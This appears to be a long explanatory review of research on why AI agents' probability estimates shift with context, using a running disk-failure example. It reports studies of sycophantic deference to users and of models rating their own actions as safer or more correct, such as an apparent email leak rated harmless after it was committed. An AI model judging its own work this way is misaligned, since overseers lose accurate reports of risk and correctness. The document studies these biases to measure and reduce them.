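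This study measured right and wrong answers, not stated probabilities, but a similar slip could produce the gap for disk 17. Suppose the irrelevant logs make an agent leave out the background rate in a quarter of its runs. If it answers 90% in those runs and 9.2% in the rest, its average answer is 29%. An agent that always overestimates slightly needs a different remedy from one that occasionally makes a large error, so the experimenter should look at the individual answers as well as their average.

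Real logs usually contain some information, which can be a good reason for the answer to change. If they show that many disks from the same batch as disk 17 have failed, the answer should rise. To test whether the content of the logs affects the answer, the experimenter can replace them with nonsense of the same length. If the answer moves just as much, their content is not the cause. If it moves only with the real logs, the experimenter has to work out whether they contain any information about the disk.

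A single sentence can also have a strong effect. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, asked five open models to choose between a masculine and a feminine pronoun to fill the gap in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." Some versions began with an extra sentence in which "his" or "her" referred to the customer. The controls were two unrelated sentences without pronouns.

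A feminine pronoun for the customer made all five models more likely to choose one for the mechanic. The unrelated sentences had a smaller effect on average, except with Llama 3.1 8B. Without any extra sentence, the choices of four models correlated with human stereotypes about each role. Adding a sentence weakened or eliminated these correlations, so a test with isolated sentences would have been misleading about how the models choose.

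Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the extra sentence only shifts a fixed preference for one pronoun. In 19% to 52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model, the choice depended on the other person's pronoun more strongly than such a shift could explain. If a dashboard always added 0.80 to the log-odds, an engineer could correct the answer by subtracting 0.80, but if the effect varied with context, the engineer would have to measure it again in each one. The result also depended on the order of the options in the prompt. With the masculine option first, gpt-oss-20b showed this stronger dependence in more than a quarter of pairs, compared with only 3% with the feminine option first.

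The researchers assume that the customer's gender is uninformative. This is reasonable but not certain, because the genders of people who appear together in real text may be slightly correlated. Telling the model that a separate coin toss decided each person's gender would remove this doubt. Asking the model to state a probability would also help, because counts of its choices don't show how far its estimate has moved.

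### Professional-looking figures

Presentation seemed to have a very large effect in an experiment on financial forecasts. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether a share price would be higher ten trading days later, which is close to a coin toss. Each model could give the client a probability, search the web, or decline because nobody can know. Aggarwal calls giving a probability *commitment* and regards declining as correct.

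| What the model saw | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 6.5% |
| The current price and an earlier one | 14.8% |
| A full panel of technical indicators | 54.0% |
| The same panel, but for a different asset | 3.5% |

The stated probabilities hardly changed. Their average distance from 50% was 4.7 percentage points with the bare question and 7.7 with the full panel. For an answer above 50%, this is like going from 54.7% to 57.7%, a difference of only 0.12 in log-odds. (If models gave a number mainly when they committed, the two averages also cover different cases and different models, so even this small change is uncertain.)

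The models therefore often committed to an answer without much confidence. Counting only answers at least 15 points away from 50% lowers the commitment rate with the full panel from 54.0% to 7.5%. Telling a client that the chance is 55% is a modest claim about something close to a coin toss, and the prompt set no penalty for making it. The forecasts were still poor, with an average Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 a model would get by always saying 50%. But the models agreed about 90% of the time on any one case, and there were only 40 cases, so a single run of misleading market trends could account for much of the poor score.

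A second experiment tested whether the figures had to be real. It used 24 market questions and compared four panels:

- a small panel with a few real figures, which produced 24.5% commitment (Aggarwal's summary calls this "no panel");
- a full panel with real figures, which produced 37.6%;
- a full panel with six indicators taken from the wrong date, which produced 38.3%;
- a full panel with every figure taken from the wrong date, which produced 36.8%.

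Aggarwal concludes that models commit because the figures are presented with authority, not because of the information they contain. But the models could not have known that the figures were false. A model that regarded technical indicators as weak evidence would respond to convincing fakes as it does to real ones. When the panel visibly belonged to a different asset, commitment fell sharply, which suggests that the models do consider whether the figures are relevant. The simplest reading is that some models overestimate what these indicators can predict, or treat having them as a reason to answer.

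The experiments varied the number of figures and whether they were true, but isolating the effect of presentation requires showing the model the same figures in a panel and in plain sentences. A second pair of versions could also tell the model that the figures are random. If the panel still produced more commitment than the sentences, the panel's appearance would be the cause.

The models also differed widely, which the overall averages don't show. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 committed 4.2% of the time with the small panel, 62.5% with the real one and 70.8% with the partly false one. The rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also rose sharply. Three models nearly always committed, and four never did, though one of those four mostly gave unreadable replies.

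Telling the models to decide first whether the question could be answered also cut commitment with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent left it at 47.6%. If an agent's prompt contains either kind of instruction and the bare question doesn't, the experimenter should test that instruction as a separate feature.

For disk 17, a dashboard might show the temperature next to the alarm. If hot disks fail more often, the temperature is evidence, and the plain-text version must include it. A red warning light that the software switches on whenever the alarm sounds adds no further evidence. The experimenter should also test the agent's actions separately, because a dashboard could leave its answer at 9% and still make it more likely to replace the disk without asking an engineer.

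### Long reading and discussion

Geng and colleagues studied the effect of larger amounts of text. They asked a model for its position on an issue, had it debate, read or do research, and then asked the same question again. They also gave it tasks in which its choice of tool implied a position. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. Another model judged which position each choice reflected. The table shows the percentage of positions and tool choices that changed.

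| Model | Positions after debate | Tool choices after debate | Positions after reading | Tool choices after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 |

The debates were about moral dilemmas and whether to answer unsafe requests, whereas the reading tests used 51 political survey questions. Because the subjects differ as well as the activities, comparing the debate and reading columns doesn't show that debate is the stronger influence. More importantly, most of these are moral and political positions rather than probabilities of checkable events, so there is no posterior for judging how far they should have moved.

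Some of the changes may also be noise, because the main results include no baseline in which the model answers the same question twice without reading anything in between. If a model picks one side 90% of the time, two of its answers will differ 18% of the time, about as often as Claude's positions changed after reading. But noise can't explain everything, because Geng and colleagues report that reading moved stated positions towards the political leaning of the text, and random variation wouldn't favour that direction.

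When one model tried to persuade another over ten rounds, the other model's stated positions changed early, but its tool choices kept changing as the conversation went on. A test of whether the surrounding text moves the probability would likewise miss much of the effect if it were run early in the conversation.

The researchers also tested whether the sentences most relevant to the survey topic caused the changes in position, by masking those closest to it in meaning. In a subset of cases chosen for this analysis, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its positions after reading conservative texts with the 200 closest sentences masked. In the same test, DeepSeek's rate fell from 16.7% to 6.7%. Geng and colleagues conclude that the broader framing of the text matters more than particular facts about the topic. But the analysis used only ten topics and three texts of each leaning, so DeepSeek's drop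 may amount to three answers out of 30. A book can also argue for a position without mentioning it directly, and masking by similarity would leave that argument in place.

A better test would use a question with a known answer and three texts of equal length: one suggesting a higher probability, one suggesting a lower probability, and one about something else. Each needs a baseline in which the model answers again without reading anything. For disk 17, the experimenter could use stories about disastrous disk failures, stories about disks that lasted for decades, and a gardening manual. Stories selected for their endings are not evidence about disk 17 when the failure rate is already known. If the disaster stories raise the answer and the gardening manual doesn't, the stories' content has caused a context effect. If all three texts raise it equally, their length is the more likely cause.

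### A user's opinion

An engineer who tells the agent "I think disk 17 is failing" may be giving it evidence. If her opinion is right for 70% of failing disks and 70% of healthy ones, and her errors are independent of the monitor's, the likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.30, or 2.3, and the correct probability rises from 9.2% to 19%. If she has seen only the same alarm, her opinion adds no evidence and the correct probability stays at 9.2%. An experimenter who compares answers with and without her opinion therefore has to establish what she knows before calling the difference *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users too readily.

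Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, added a control for this. They asked for probabilities in three versions: with no opinion, with a named third person's opinion favouring the outcome in question, and with the same opinion from the user. The difference between the first two shows how much the opinion moves the probability when it comes from someone other than the user, and the difference between the last two shows the extra effect of the opinion coming from the user.

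The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an act was moral, and whether it was acceptable in a particular culture. The table shows the average changes in log-odds for five of the models when the researchers asked directly for a probability.

| Model | No opinion to user | No opinion to third person | Third person to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.551 | −0.079 | 0.624 |
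| Mistral 7B | 0.641 | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.294 | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.398 | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.152 | 0.083 | 0.069 |

Without the third person, GPT-4o mini would look more sycophantic than Phi-4. With this control, most of its change turns out to be a response to anyone's opinion, and the extra weight for the user would move an answer of 9% only to 9.6%. The small Llama model ignores the third person and defers to the user, which would move 9% to about 16%. (Few of these models were large even when the study appeared, so the results may not carry over to current agents.)

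The control works only if the user and the third person are equally likely to be right. A user may know more about her own conversation or data centre than a stranger with a common first name, and then it is sensible to give her view more weight. The prompt therefore has to include what each person knows.

*BASIL* also measures whether opinions make a model less rational. Like Chen and colleagues, it calculates the posterior implied by each model's own numbers and compares it with the probability the model gave after hearing the opinion. When a model's answer was already above its implied posterior and the user's opinion pushed it higher, the error grew for every model in the table, whereas the error shrank when the answer had been too low.

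This follows almost from arithmetic, since raising a probability makes it less accurate if it was too high and usually more accurate if it was too low. Atwell and colleagues rightly say that improving a low estimate this way doesn't show better reasoning. But their implied posterior leaves out the person's opinion, so even a justified response to it counts as an error. An agent that moves from 9.2% to 19% after hearing from the 70% reliable engineer would score badly, even though 19% is correct. To fix this, the experimenter could also ask the model how likely the person would be to hold this opinion if the disk were failing and if it were healthy, and include both numbers in the calculation.

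Four versions of the data centre prompt can distinguish deference from reasonable updating. The opinion comes from either the user or a colleague, and the prompt says either that this person has seen only the alarm or that the person has inspected the disk independently and is right 70% of the time. The correct answer is 9.2% if the person has seen only the alarm and 19% if the person has inspected the disk, whoever gives the opinion. A model that answers 19% whenever the opinion comes from the user and 9.2% whenever it comes from the colleague is deferring to the user, even though its average answer across the four versions matches the average of the correct answers.

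## Finding whether the model's own role and earlier choices move the probability

An agent that sees the alarm for disk 17 also has a job to finish and a record of what it has done. It may have ordered a replacement ten minutes ago. If the experimenter now asks how likely disk 17 is to be failing, a low probability would imply that the order was a mistake. A bare question comes with no job or history, so the agent's role and earlier choices could explain a difference between the two probabilities that remains after the experimenter has removed the irrelevant logs and the dashboard.

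### Three changes that leave the evidence alone

Suppose the agent ordered the replacement because of the alarm, can close its ticket only if the disk is failing, and has little room to reason. It gives a 30% probability that the disk is failing, compared with 9% in the bare question. The experimenter can attribute the earlier steps, word for word, to another agent, reverse the goal so that the ticket closes if the disk is healthy, or allow much more reasoning. This table uses invented numbers to show what the agent would answer if a single explanation accounted for the whole gap.

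| Explanation | Original task | Another agent placed the order | Ticket closes if healthy | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to its own earlier choice | 30% | 9% | 30% | 30% |
| Pull of the goal | 30% | 30% | 2% | 30% |
| Too little reasoning | 30% | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| None of these | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The 2% assumes that the reversed goal lowers the log-odds as much as the original goal raised them.

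The right answer is 9.2% in every version, as long as the changes don't accidentally add evidence. Another agent's order is evidence if that agent may have inspected the disk, so the prompt has to say that the agent saw only the alarm. A ticket that closes when the disk is healthy could suggest that somebody already thinks the disk is healthy, so the prompt should say that software assigns the tickets at random.

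The experimenter should also vary how much the model can reason on the bare question. If the bare answer also rises to 30% when the model can reason only briefly, a shortage of reasoning is enough to explain the gap, and the agent may be using its reasoning for other parts of the job. If the bare answer stays at 9%, the task itself makes the calculation harder.

### Seeing its own earlier answer

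Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, and then asked each question again. The second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". They measured confidence with calibrated token probabilities. When the second prompt added no other information, the model's confidence in its first choice stayed almost exactly the same with the answer hidden and rose by an average of 0.21 with the answer visible. A rise from 75% to 96%, for example, multiplies the odds by 8, nearly as much as the alarm does for disk 17. The visible answer contained no new evidence about the city, because the model had produced it from the same question.

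The researchers then told the model that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. Across versions with and without further advice, Gemma had changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its own first choice and 32.5% when it couldn't. With the new label, the rates were 33.2% and 31.3%, so seeing the first answer no longer made Gemma less likely to change it. These rates don't measure how far its confidence moved. If anything, a rational model would give more weight to another model's answer than to its own earlier one, because another model's answer is at least some evidence about a latitude.

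Text tends to repeat itself, so copying could also raise the token probability of an earlier answer. To check this, the researchers planted wrong answers to a trivial question about which of two numbers was even. Gemma changed these 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its own answer, so it was rereading the question, though it might still copy more when it is unsure. The effect also appeared with fictional cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt, which is closer to how an agent works with evidence in its context window.

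*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models rate the correctness or risk of actions that agents might take, such as writing code patches and forwarding emails. The models rated each action on a ten-point scale. The action appeared either in a user's message in a fresh context or in the model's own turn. Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn, especially when they had actually produced it.

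The ratings separated good patches from faulty ones less reliably when the patches appeared as the model's own work. In a fresh context, 99% of the time, a patch that passed its tests got a higher rating than one that failed. The figure fell to 92% when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in the same reply, mainly because faulty patches received higher ratings. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak as 9 or 10 in a fresh context and as 0 after committing it.

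Stating who wrote a patch made little difference when the patch was in a user's message. The average rating typically moved by less than half a point whether the prompt credited the model itself, another model or nobody. In the city experiment, by contrast, a label removed the effect. Both results make sense if a model treats text in its own turn as its own unless told otherwise, and if claims about who wrote other text have little effect on its ratings.

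For disk 17, the experimenter should therefore vary where the order appears (in the agent's own turn or a user's message) separately from who is said to have written it. The transcript should come from a real run by the same model, even though a prewritten one is more convenient, because Khullar and colleagues found that the effect often shrank or vanished when another model had produced the action. They measured ratings, which don't convert into probabilities, and did not test long tasks.

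### Confidence and commitment

Kumaran found that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will later keep or withdraw an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. This suggests that a confidence rating can reflect a choice the model has not yet stated. The models had not been told they would face this choice when they gave their ratings.

By itself, this difference is weak evidence that confidence measures commitment. Suppose a model honestly estimates its chance of being right and keeps every answer above 60%. Its ratings then predict its decisions perfectly. They predict correctness less well, because some answers with an honest 80% are wrong. Kumaran recognises this problem and tries to solve it by removing the part of the rating that follows the evidence:

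1. Take the calibrated token probability of the chosen answer as a measure of the evidence behind it. In the models without reasoning, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated ratings did.
2. Work out the rating that usually goes with each token probability, and subtract it from the actual rating. If a token probability of 70% usually goes with a rating of 80 and the model says 95, the remainder is +15.
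3. Check whether the remainder predicts correctness, the later decision, or both.

What was left of the verbal-scale rating after removing the token probability predicted the decision in all eight combinations of model and question set, with a median concordance of 0.64. But it predicted correctness only about as well as guessing, with a median of 0.49. What was left of the token probability after removing the verbal rating predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

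Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence reflects a model's readiness to commit to its answer. The ratings and later decisions do share something unrelated to whether the answer is correct, but this could be either commitment or a repeatable error in estimating correctness. A model that mistakes a hard question for an easy one will rate its answer too highly and also keep it, even if it is trying to estimate its chance of being right. Random noise in the ratings is an unlikely explanation, because it would not carry over to a later decision.

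Activations provide some further evidence. In Gemma 4 31B, a simple classifier predicted the later decision with a concordance of 0.94 from activations recorded just after the answer, before the model was told about the decision. The concordance was only 0.68 with activations recorded before the answer, which means that much of this signal appears once the model has chosen. Correctness was harder to predict, with a concordance of 0.66 after the answer. Adding the part of an activation pattern that was specific to verbal confidence also changed how often the model withdrew its answers.

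The four reasoning models showed the same pattern in 15 of 16 combinations. However, the subtraction is less informative for them because the token probability of a final answer leaves out most of the uncertainty in the reasoning before it.

To look for a commitment effect on disk 17, the experimenter could ask for the probability just before and just after the agent orders a replacement. Comparing runs that ended in an order with runs that didn't would be misleading, since the agent probably orders more often when its estimate is already high. It is better to copy a single run at the moment of choice, write "order" into some copies and "keep" into others, and then ask. If the answers differ, the written choice has moved the probability. (The planted choice is not quite the agent's own, which may weaken the effect.)

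### Predicting success during a long task

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, by Barkan, Black and Sourbut, examines another probability in which an agent has a stake, its own chance of success. In the first of the paper's three experiments, Llama, GPT and Claude models predicted whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks. The prompt warned that failing after a confident prediction would have serious consequences. Every model still overestimated its success rate, though stronger Claude models did so by less than weaker ones. The researchers turned reasoning off so that a model couldn't solve the task in its hidden reasoning before making its prediction.

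The second experiment gave models a record of their own results. In each of 512 sequences, a model received nine offers of work in a row. Each task earned $1 if the model succeeded and cost $1 if it failed, and the researchers chose the tasks so that it would succeed half the time. Every model's average predicted chance of success stayed above 50%, even after failures had appeared in its context. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the time, but its stated probability fell much less. GPT-4.1's predictions and decisions hardly changed. The paper attributes the larger change in Sonnet's decisions to risk aversion. The prompt may also have contributed, because it told models to decline any offer they were not confident about.

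The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. The agents could make up to 70 tool calls, and after each one they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding. The ten models, counting some reasoning settings as separate models, included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, GPT-5.1 and several versions of Claude Sonnet. All the Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The paper shows the size of these changes only in a plot. The Sonnet models' ability to tell future successes from failures improved early on, then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail.

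A change during a task is not an inconsistency, since the agent has read files and run tests in the meantime. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) states the standard as a formula,

cₜ ≈ P(Y = 1 | hₜ),

where cₜ is the agent's confidence at step t, hₜ is everything it has seen and done by then, and Y is 1 if the whole task succeeds. As hₜ grows, cₜ should move.

However, the average estimate over many tasks should not move, because accurate predictions don't drift in a predictable direction, as the example of the two alarms showed. The Sonnet models' average erred by starting above their true success rate and then rising further. Easy tasks could distort the average by finishing early and dropping out, but Barkan and colleagues kept each finished task in the average at its last estimate.

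This error still doesn't show that a bare question would get a different answer. To find out, the experimenter would have to give the same transcript to the same model in a fresh context. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues ran a close version of this test in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They had one copy of the model read another copy's unfinished work on 100 harder software tasks and estimate the chance of success.

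| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate after 25% of the run | After 50% | After 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% |

These reviewers became less confident as the run went on, whereas the Sonnet agents became more confident in their own work. We would expect this difference if agents favour their own earlier choices, but the models and tasks also differed, and the reviewers' prompt asked them to look for signs of confusion. The reviewers' doubts also did little to identify failures, because their confidence fell about as much on successful runs as on failed ones. Asking the acting agent and a fresh copy about the same transcripts, in the same words, would show whether an agent's confidence depends on having made the choices itself.

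The same paper compared how models rated finished patches from their own family and from other families. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher, and Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. GPT's patches did succeed more often than Gemini's. This comparison can't isolate the effect of authorship because the patches themselves differed.

### Taking sides

The two sides in a debate argue for opposite conclusions, so the goal reverses automatically. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 debates between ten models on six policy motions in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. After each of three speeches, the debaters privately estimated their own chance of winning.

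Exactly one side wins each debate, so accurate estimates of the chance of winning must average 50% across both sides, even if the motion favors one. The average was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the last. In 61.7% of the debates, both debaters ended above 75%. Each debater gave its estimate before reading the opponent's latest speech, so the two had different evidence, and the paper goes too far in calling two such high estimates logically impossible. But different evidence can't explain why the average was so far above 50%.

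Debaters facing an identical model gave themselves an average 64.1% chance of winning at the start and 75.2% at the end. When the prompt also told them that their chance was exactly 50%, they started at 50.0% and finished at 57.1%. Stating the right probability removed the initial bias but only part of the later rise.

Some of the excess may come from the prompt, which described the number as a bet and told models to think of it in dollars. Someone who sees a 60% chance of winning may reasonably bet more than $60. Every debater was also judging speeches it had written, so the assigned side isn't the only possible cause. Assigning a model a side but giving it someone else's speeches would separate the two effects. For disk 17, the equivalent test is to reverse which answer closes the ticket before the agent has made any choices.

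Kaddour and colleagues changed the reviewers' role by telling them to look for bugs instead of checking whether a patch was correct. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 on patches that failed, so the new role lowered its estimates without making it better at telling the two apart. Gemini's fell by 5 and 18 points, and Claude's by 8 and 16, though these differences could be due to chance. The reviewers looking for bugs also took more steps, 23.4 on average against 12.7, and may have found more evidence. A test of the role alone would give both reviewers the same files and no tools.

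### Reasoning effort and suspected tests

In Filbry and colleagues' invented protein worlds, recent models came close to the exact posterior when the evidence was clearly stated and they reasoned at length. Reasoning has helped less when models judge their own work. Khullar and colleagues varied Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget while it rated risky code, both in a fresh context and in its own turn, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. In Barkan and colleagues' long tasks, reasoning models were no better than other models at predicting their own success, and some were worse. A plausible reason is that reasoning mainly corrects calculations, and an agent has no formula for the chance that its own patch is faulty. There is a formula for Disk 17, so more reasoning is more likely to help there.

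A model's suspicion that it is being tested could also produce a gap. The bare question about disk 17 looks like an exam problem and may prompt the model to apply Bayes' rule, whereas the maintenance task looks like ordinary work. None of these studies varied this suspicion while measuring a probability, and none changed only a job title. Barkan and colleagues told the agents in their long tasks that they were being evaluated on the accuracy of their estimates. The agents were still overconfident, so announcing a test does not guarantee good estimates. The effect of the announcement is unknown because there was no version without it.

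An experiment could add one of three sentences to both the bare question and the task, saying that this is a test, that the data centre is real, or something irrelevant of the same length. If the model's suspicion that it is being tested causes the gap, calling the task a test should lower the answer given there towards 9%, and calling the data centre real should raise the answer to the bare question towards 30%. The model may not believe the added sentence, so the experimenter should ask it in a separate branch for the probability that this is a test. If that probability is the same whichever sentence was added, the experiment has varied only the wording and can't show what suspicion does.

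## Choosing which probability to use and reducing the difference

Suppose the gap remains after testing, and the model gives 9% for disk 17 in the bare question and 30% in the maintenance task. If the pair is sound, at least one answer is wrong, but the gap doesn't show which. The company still needs a single number to compare with its 20% threshold.

### Finding out which answer is better

For disk 17, the bare answer is clearly the better choice because it almost exactly matches the posterior of 9.2%. But bare questions aren't better in general. If the company sends the agent only disks with read errors, the right answer is 71%, and a bare question that omits this fact gives the less accurate of the two probabilities.

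Where nobody can compute the posterior, recorded outcomes can settle the matter over many disks. The better version is the one with the lower *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a failing disk, 0 for a healthy one). Of the 98 disks that set off the alarm, 9 are failing and 89 are healthy, so giving every one of them the same probability produces these scores:

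| Answer for every disk | Penalty per failing disk | Penalty per healthy disk | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.828 | 0.008 | 0.083 |
| 30% | 0.490 | 0.090 | 0.127 |
| 1% (ignores the alarm) | 0.980 | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Answering 30% instead of 9% adds 0.043 to the score, which makes it a worse answer than ignoring the alarm. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) excluded forecasters that scored worse than 0.25, the result of always saying 50%. This standard is very lax for rare events such as disk failures, since both 1% and 30% pass it easily.

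The Brier score reflects the cost of decisions averaged over different thresholds. Suppose a needless replacement costs τ and a missed failure costs 1 − τ, so the best threshold is τ. If we compare the stated probability q with every threshold from 0 to 1 and average the costs, a failing disk costs (1 − q)²/2 and a healthy one q²/2, which is half the Brier penalty in each case. The score therefore suits a company that doesn't yet know its costs, or whose costs vary a lot. A company that always uses a 20% threshold should add up its actual costs instead, because an answer of 15% has a worse Brier score than 9% but leads to the same decision.

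Sometimes there is neither a posterior nor a record of outcomes. The experimenter then has to check which version left out evidence or counted it twice. Asking the model what it considered is a start, but its account may be wrong, and changing the evidence is a better test:

- Delete the ticket that repeats the dashboard's alarm. If the task's answer falls from 30% to 9%, the agent was counting the alarm twice.
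- Raise the monitor's false-alarm rate from 9% to 45% in both versions. The right answer falls to 2%, so a version that still gives 30% isn't using the rate.
- Look at the individual runs. An average of 30% could come from an agent that counts the alarm once in half its runs (9%) and twice in the other half (50%).

If none of this identifies the faulty version, averaging the two answers is reasonable. The squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the two squared errors. For disk 17 the average is 19.5%, which adds about 0.011 to the best possible Brier score, while picking one answer at random would add about 0.022. Averaging is a poor choice once one version is known to have omitted the failure rate.

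### Asking in a branch or a fresh instance

Asking in a branch keeps the question out of the agent's task but doesn't improve the answer, which is still 30%. The advantage of the branch is that ordinary software can take the number and apply the threshold, so the action at least follows from the probability.

The alternative is to show the agent the probability and let it decide. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B on tables of data, weather descriptions and clinical notes, all with known posteriors. The model stated a probability and then chose an action under a given loss function, either in a separate conversation or in the same one, where it could still see its stated probability. It made better decisions when it could see the probability. The losses caused by wrong probabilities were necessarily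 the same in both formats, because the model stated its probability before the formats diverged. An agent that sees its own estimate of 30% will probably act more consistently with it, but may also stick to it, as Gemma did when it could see its earlier answers about latitudes.

Software is still the safer way to apply a threshold. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probability directly, it reliably chose the right action with medium reasoning, but without reasoning its choices agreed with the probability only 87% to 90% of the time.

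A *fresh instance* is a new conversation with the same model that contains only the evidence and the question. It removes the agent's role, its earlier choices and the irrelevant logs all at once, so if any of these caused the gap, the answer should return to about 9%. Each probability requires an extra call to the model, or several if one answer is too noisy.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as evidence. The agent may pass on the alarm but leave out that it only receives disks with read errors, or that the dashboard and the ticket share a monitor. The fresh instance cannot recover either fact. Letting the agent write a summary is especially risky, because an agent that already regards disk 17 as faulty may select the evidence that supports this. It is better for software to copy the tool outputs word for word and attach a fixed description of how disks reach the agent. This works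 well for alarms, but less well for a fault that shows only in a pattern across six hours of logs, because most of the work is then selecting the relevant lines.

### Keeping a written record

The agent could also write down its current probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. Filbry and colleagues favour an explicit record partly because people can inspect it. A record also remains available when a long conversation no longer fits in the context window.

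A written record can also preserve mistakes. Suppose the agent mistakenly writes "disk 17: 30%" after the first alarm, and an independent monitor then raises another. If the agent updates correctly from that record, it reaches 81% instead of the 50% it would have reached from a correct first entry, and the error remains even if every later step is correct.

Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, tested how well models perform when they have only such a record. At each step, the model updated a description of what it believed with the latest observation, then chose an action without seeing the earlier history. The tests covered five settings, including the word game Wordle, the code-breaking game Mastermind and simulated customer service, with 40 tasks in each. By the twentieth step, the records were on average 21% to 52% as long as the full histories, depending on the model.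 But success rates were up to 50% lower for DeepSeek V3, 58% lower for DeepSeek R1 and 17% lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro than with the full history.

Errors in the records often explained the drop. Some records contained a faulty inference, such as the assumption that a secret code could not repeat a character, and some contained invented memories of earlier moves. The models corrected themselves when a later observation contradicted the record, but by then they had wasted turns. Where the loss was large, models generally did better with both the record and the full history than with the record alone. Training that rewarded a model for records from which past information could be reconstructed cut its disadvantage in a collaborative coding task from 21% to 8%.

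Another safeguard is to check updates to the agent's record before accepting them. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that records the state of its surroundings, with a source and a confidence level for each entry. After every observation, the agent drafts an update, a separate step checks for entries that contradict each other or the evidence, and the agent revises the draft before saving it. The full system, which also detects when an agent is stuck, had the best overall results on four benchmarks with each of three models. On one benchmark for diagnosing faults, it beat the strongest competing method by up to 38% in relative terms.

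These results concern success at tasks. A check for contradictions is much better at catching a microwave recorded as both open and closed than at catching a wrong probability, because an alarm doesn't contradict an entry such as "disk 17: 30%". For anyone to detect that 30% is wrong, the record has to show the calculation: a failure rate of 1 in 100, one alarm from monitor A, detection and false-alarm rates of 90% and 9%, and a result of 9.2%. Someone can then redo the calculation, and the agent can recognise a second message from monitor A as a copy.

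### Computing the update in code

If the rates are available, there is little reason to ask a language model to do the multiplication at all. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the software coordinating an agent should hold the probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule, while language models and tools supply the evidence. After a message z from source i, the new probability of each possibility y is

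new P(y) ∝ old P(y) × P(z | y)^αᵢ.

The exponent αᵢ is a weight for the source. A weight of 1 gives the ordinary Bayes' rule, and a weight of 0 gives the message no effect. Suppose a second alarm comes from a monitor that shares some of its wiring with the first, and the engineer gives it a weight of 0.5. The alarm multiplies the odds by √10 ≈ 3.2 instead of 10, and the probability rises from 9.2% to 24% instead of 50%.

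The calculation is exact and easy to inspect, and every conversation can use the same number. Gemini's results with code in the invented protein worlds also show how much a calculation can improve when software does the arithmetic. But the answer is only as good as the rates. If the code uses a false-alarm rate of 2% instead of 9%, it returns 31% every time, with no random variation to suggest an error. Code that treats a copied alarm as independent evidence will also return 50% every time.

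Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They recommend recalibrating the rates against recorded outcomes, giving less weight to related sources, and handing a case to a person when the result depends on doubtful assumptions. Their position paper includes worked designs but no experiment measuring the benefit. They also accept that ordinary prompting works well in short tasks where mistakes do little harm, and that there is little evidence that an explicit Bayesian layer is necessary to do better.

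Much of an agent's evidence has no known error rate. An engineer might write that the disk "sounds a bit off", and a language model then has to estimate how much more often people say this about failing disks than about healthy ones. That estimate can also vary with the context, so using code shifts part of the problem to this estimate. Code is clearly the best remedy for disk 17, where the company knows all the rates. For the engineer's remark, "I don't know" is a legitimate entry, and the program should try several likelihood ratios to see whether the decision changes.

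### Stabilising answers by resampling

Another approach changes the model itself, unlike the remedies so far, to try to make its probabilities more stable. It uses a condition called the *martingale property*, which means that the expected next probability equals the present one, as it did for disk 17 before the second monitor reported.

*From Drift to Coherence* applies the condition to a model that answers the same multiple-choice question again and again in one conversation. Let θₙ be its probabilities for the next answer after it has written n answers, A₁ to Aₙ. The martingale property requires

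E[θₙ₊₁ | A₁, …, Aₙ] = θₙ.

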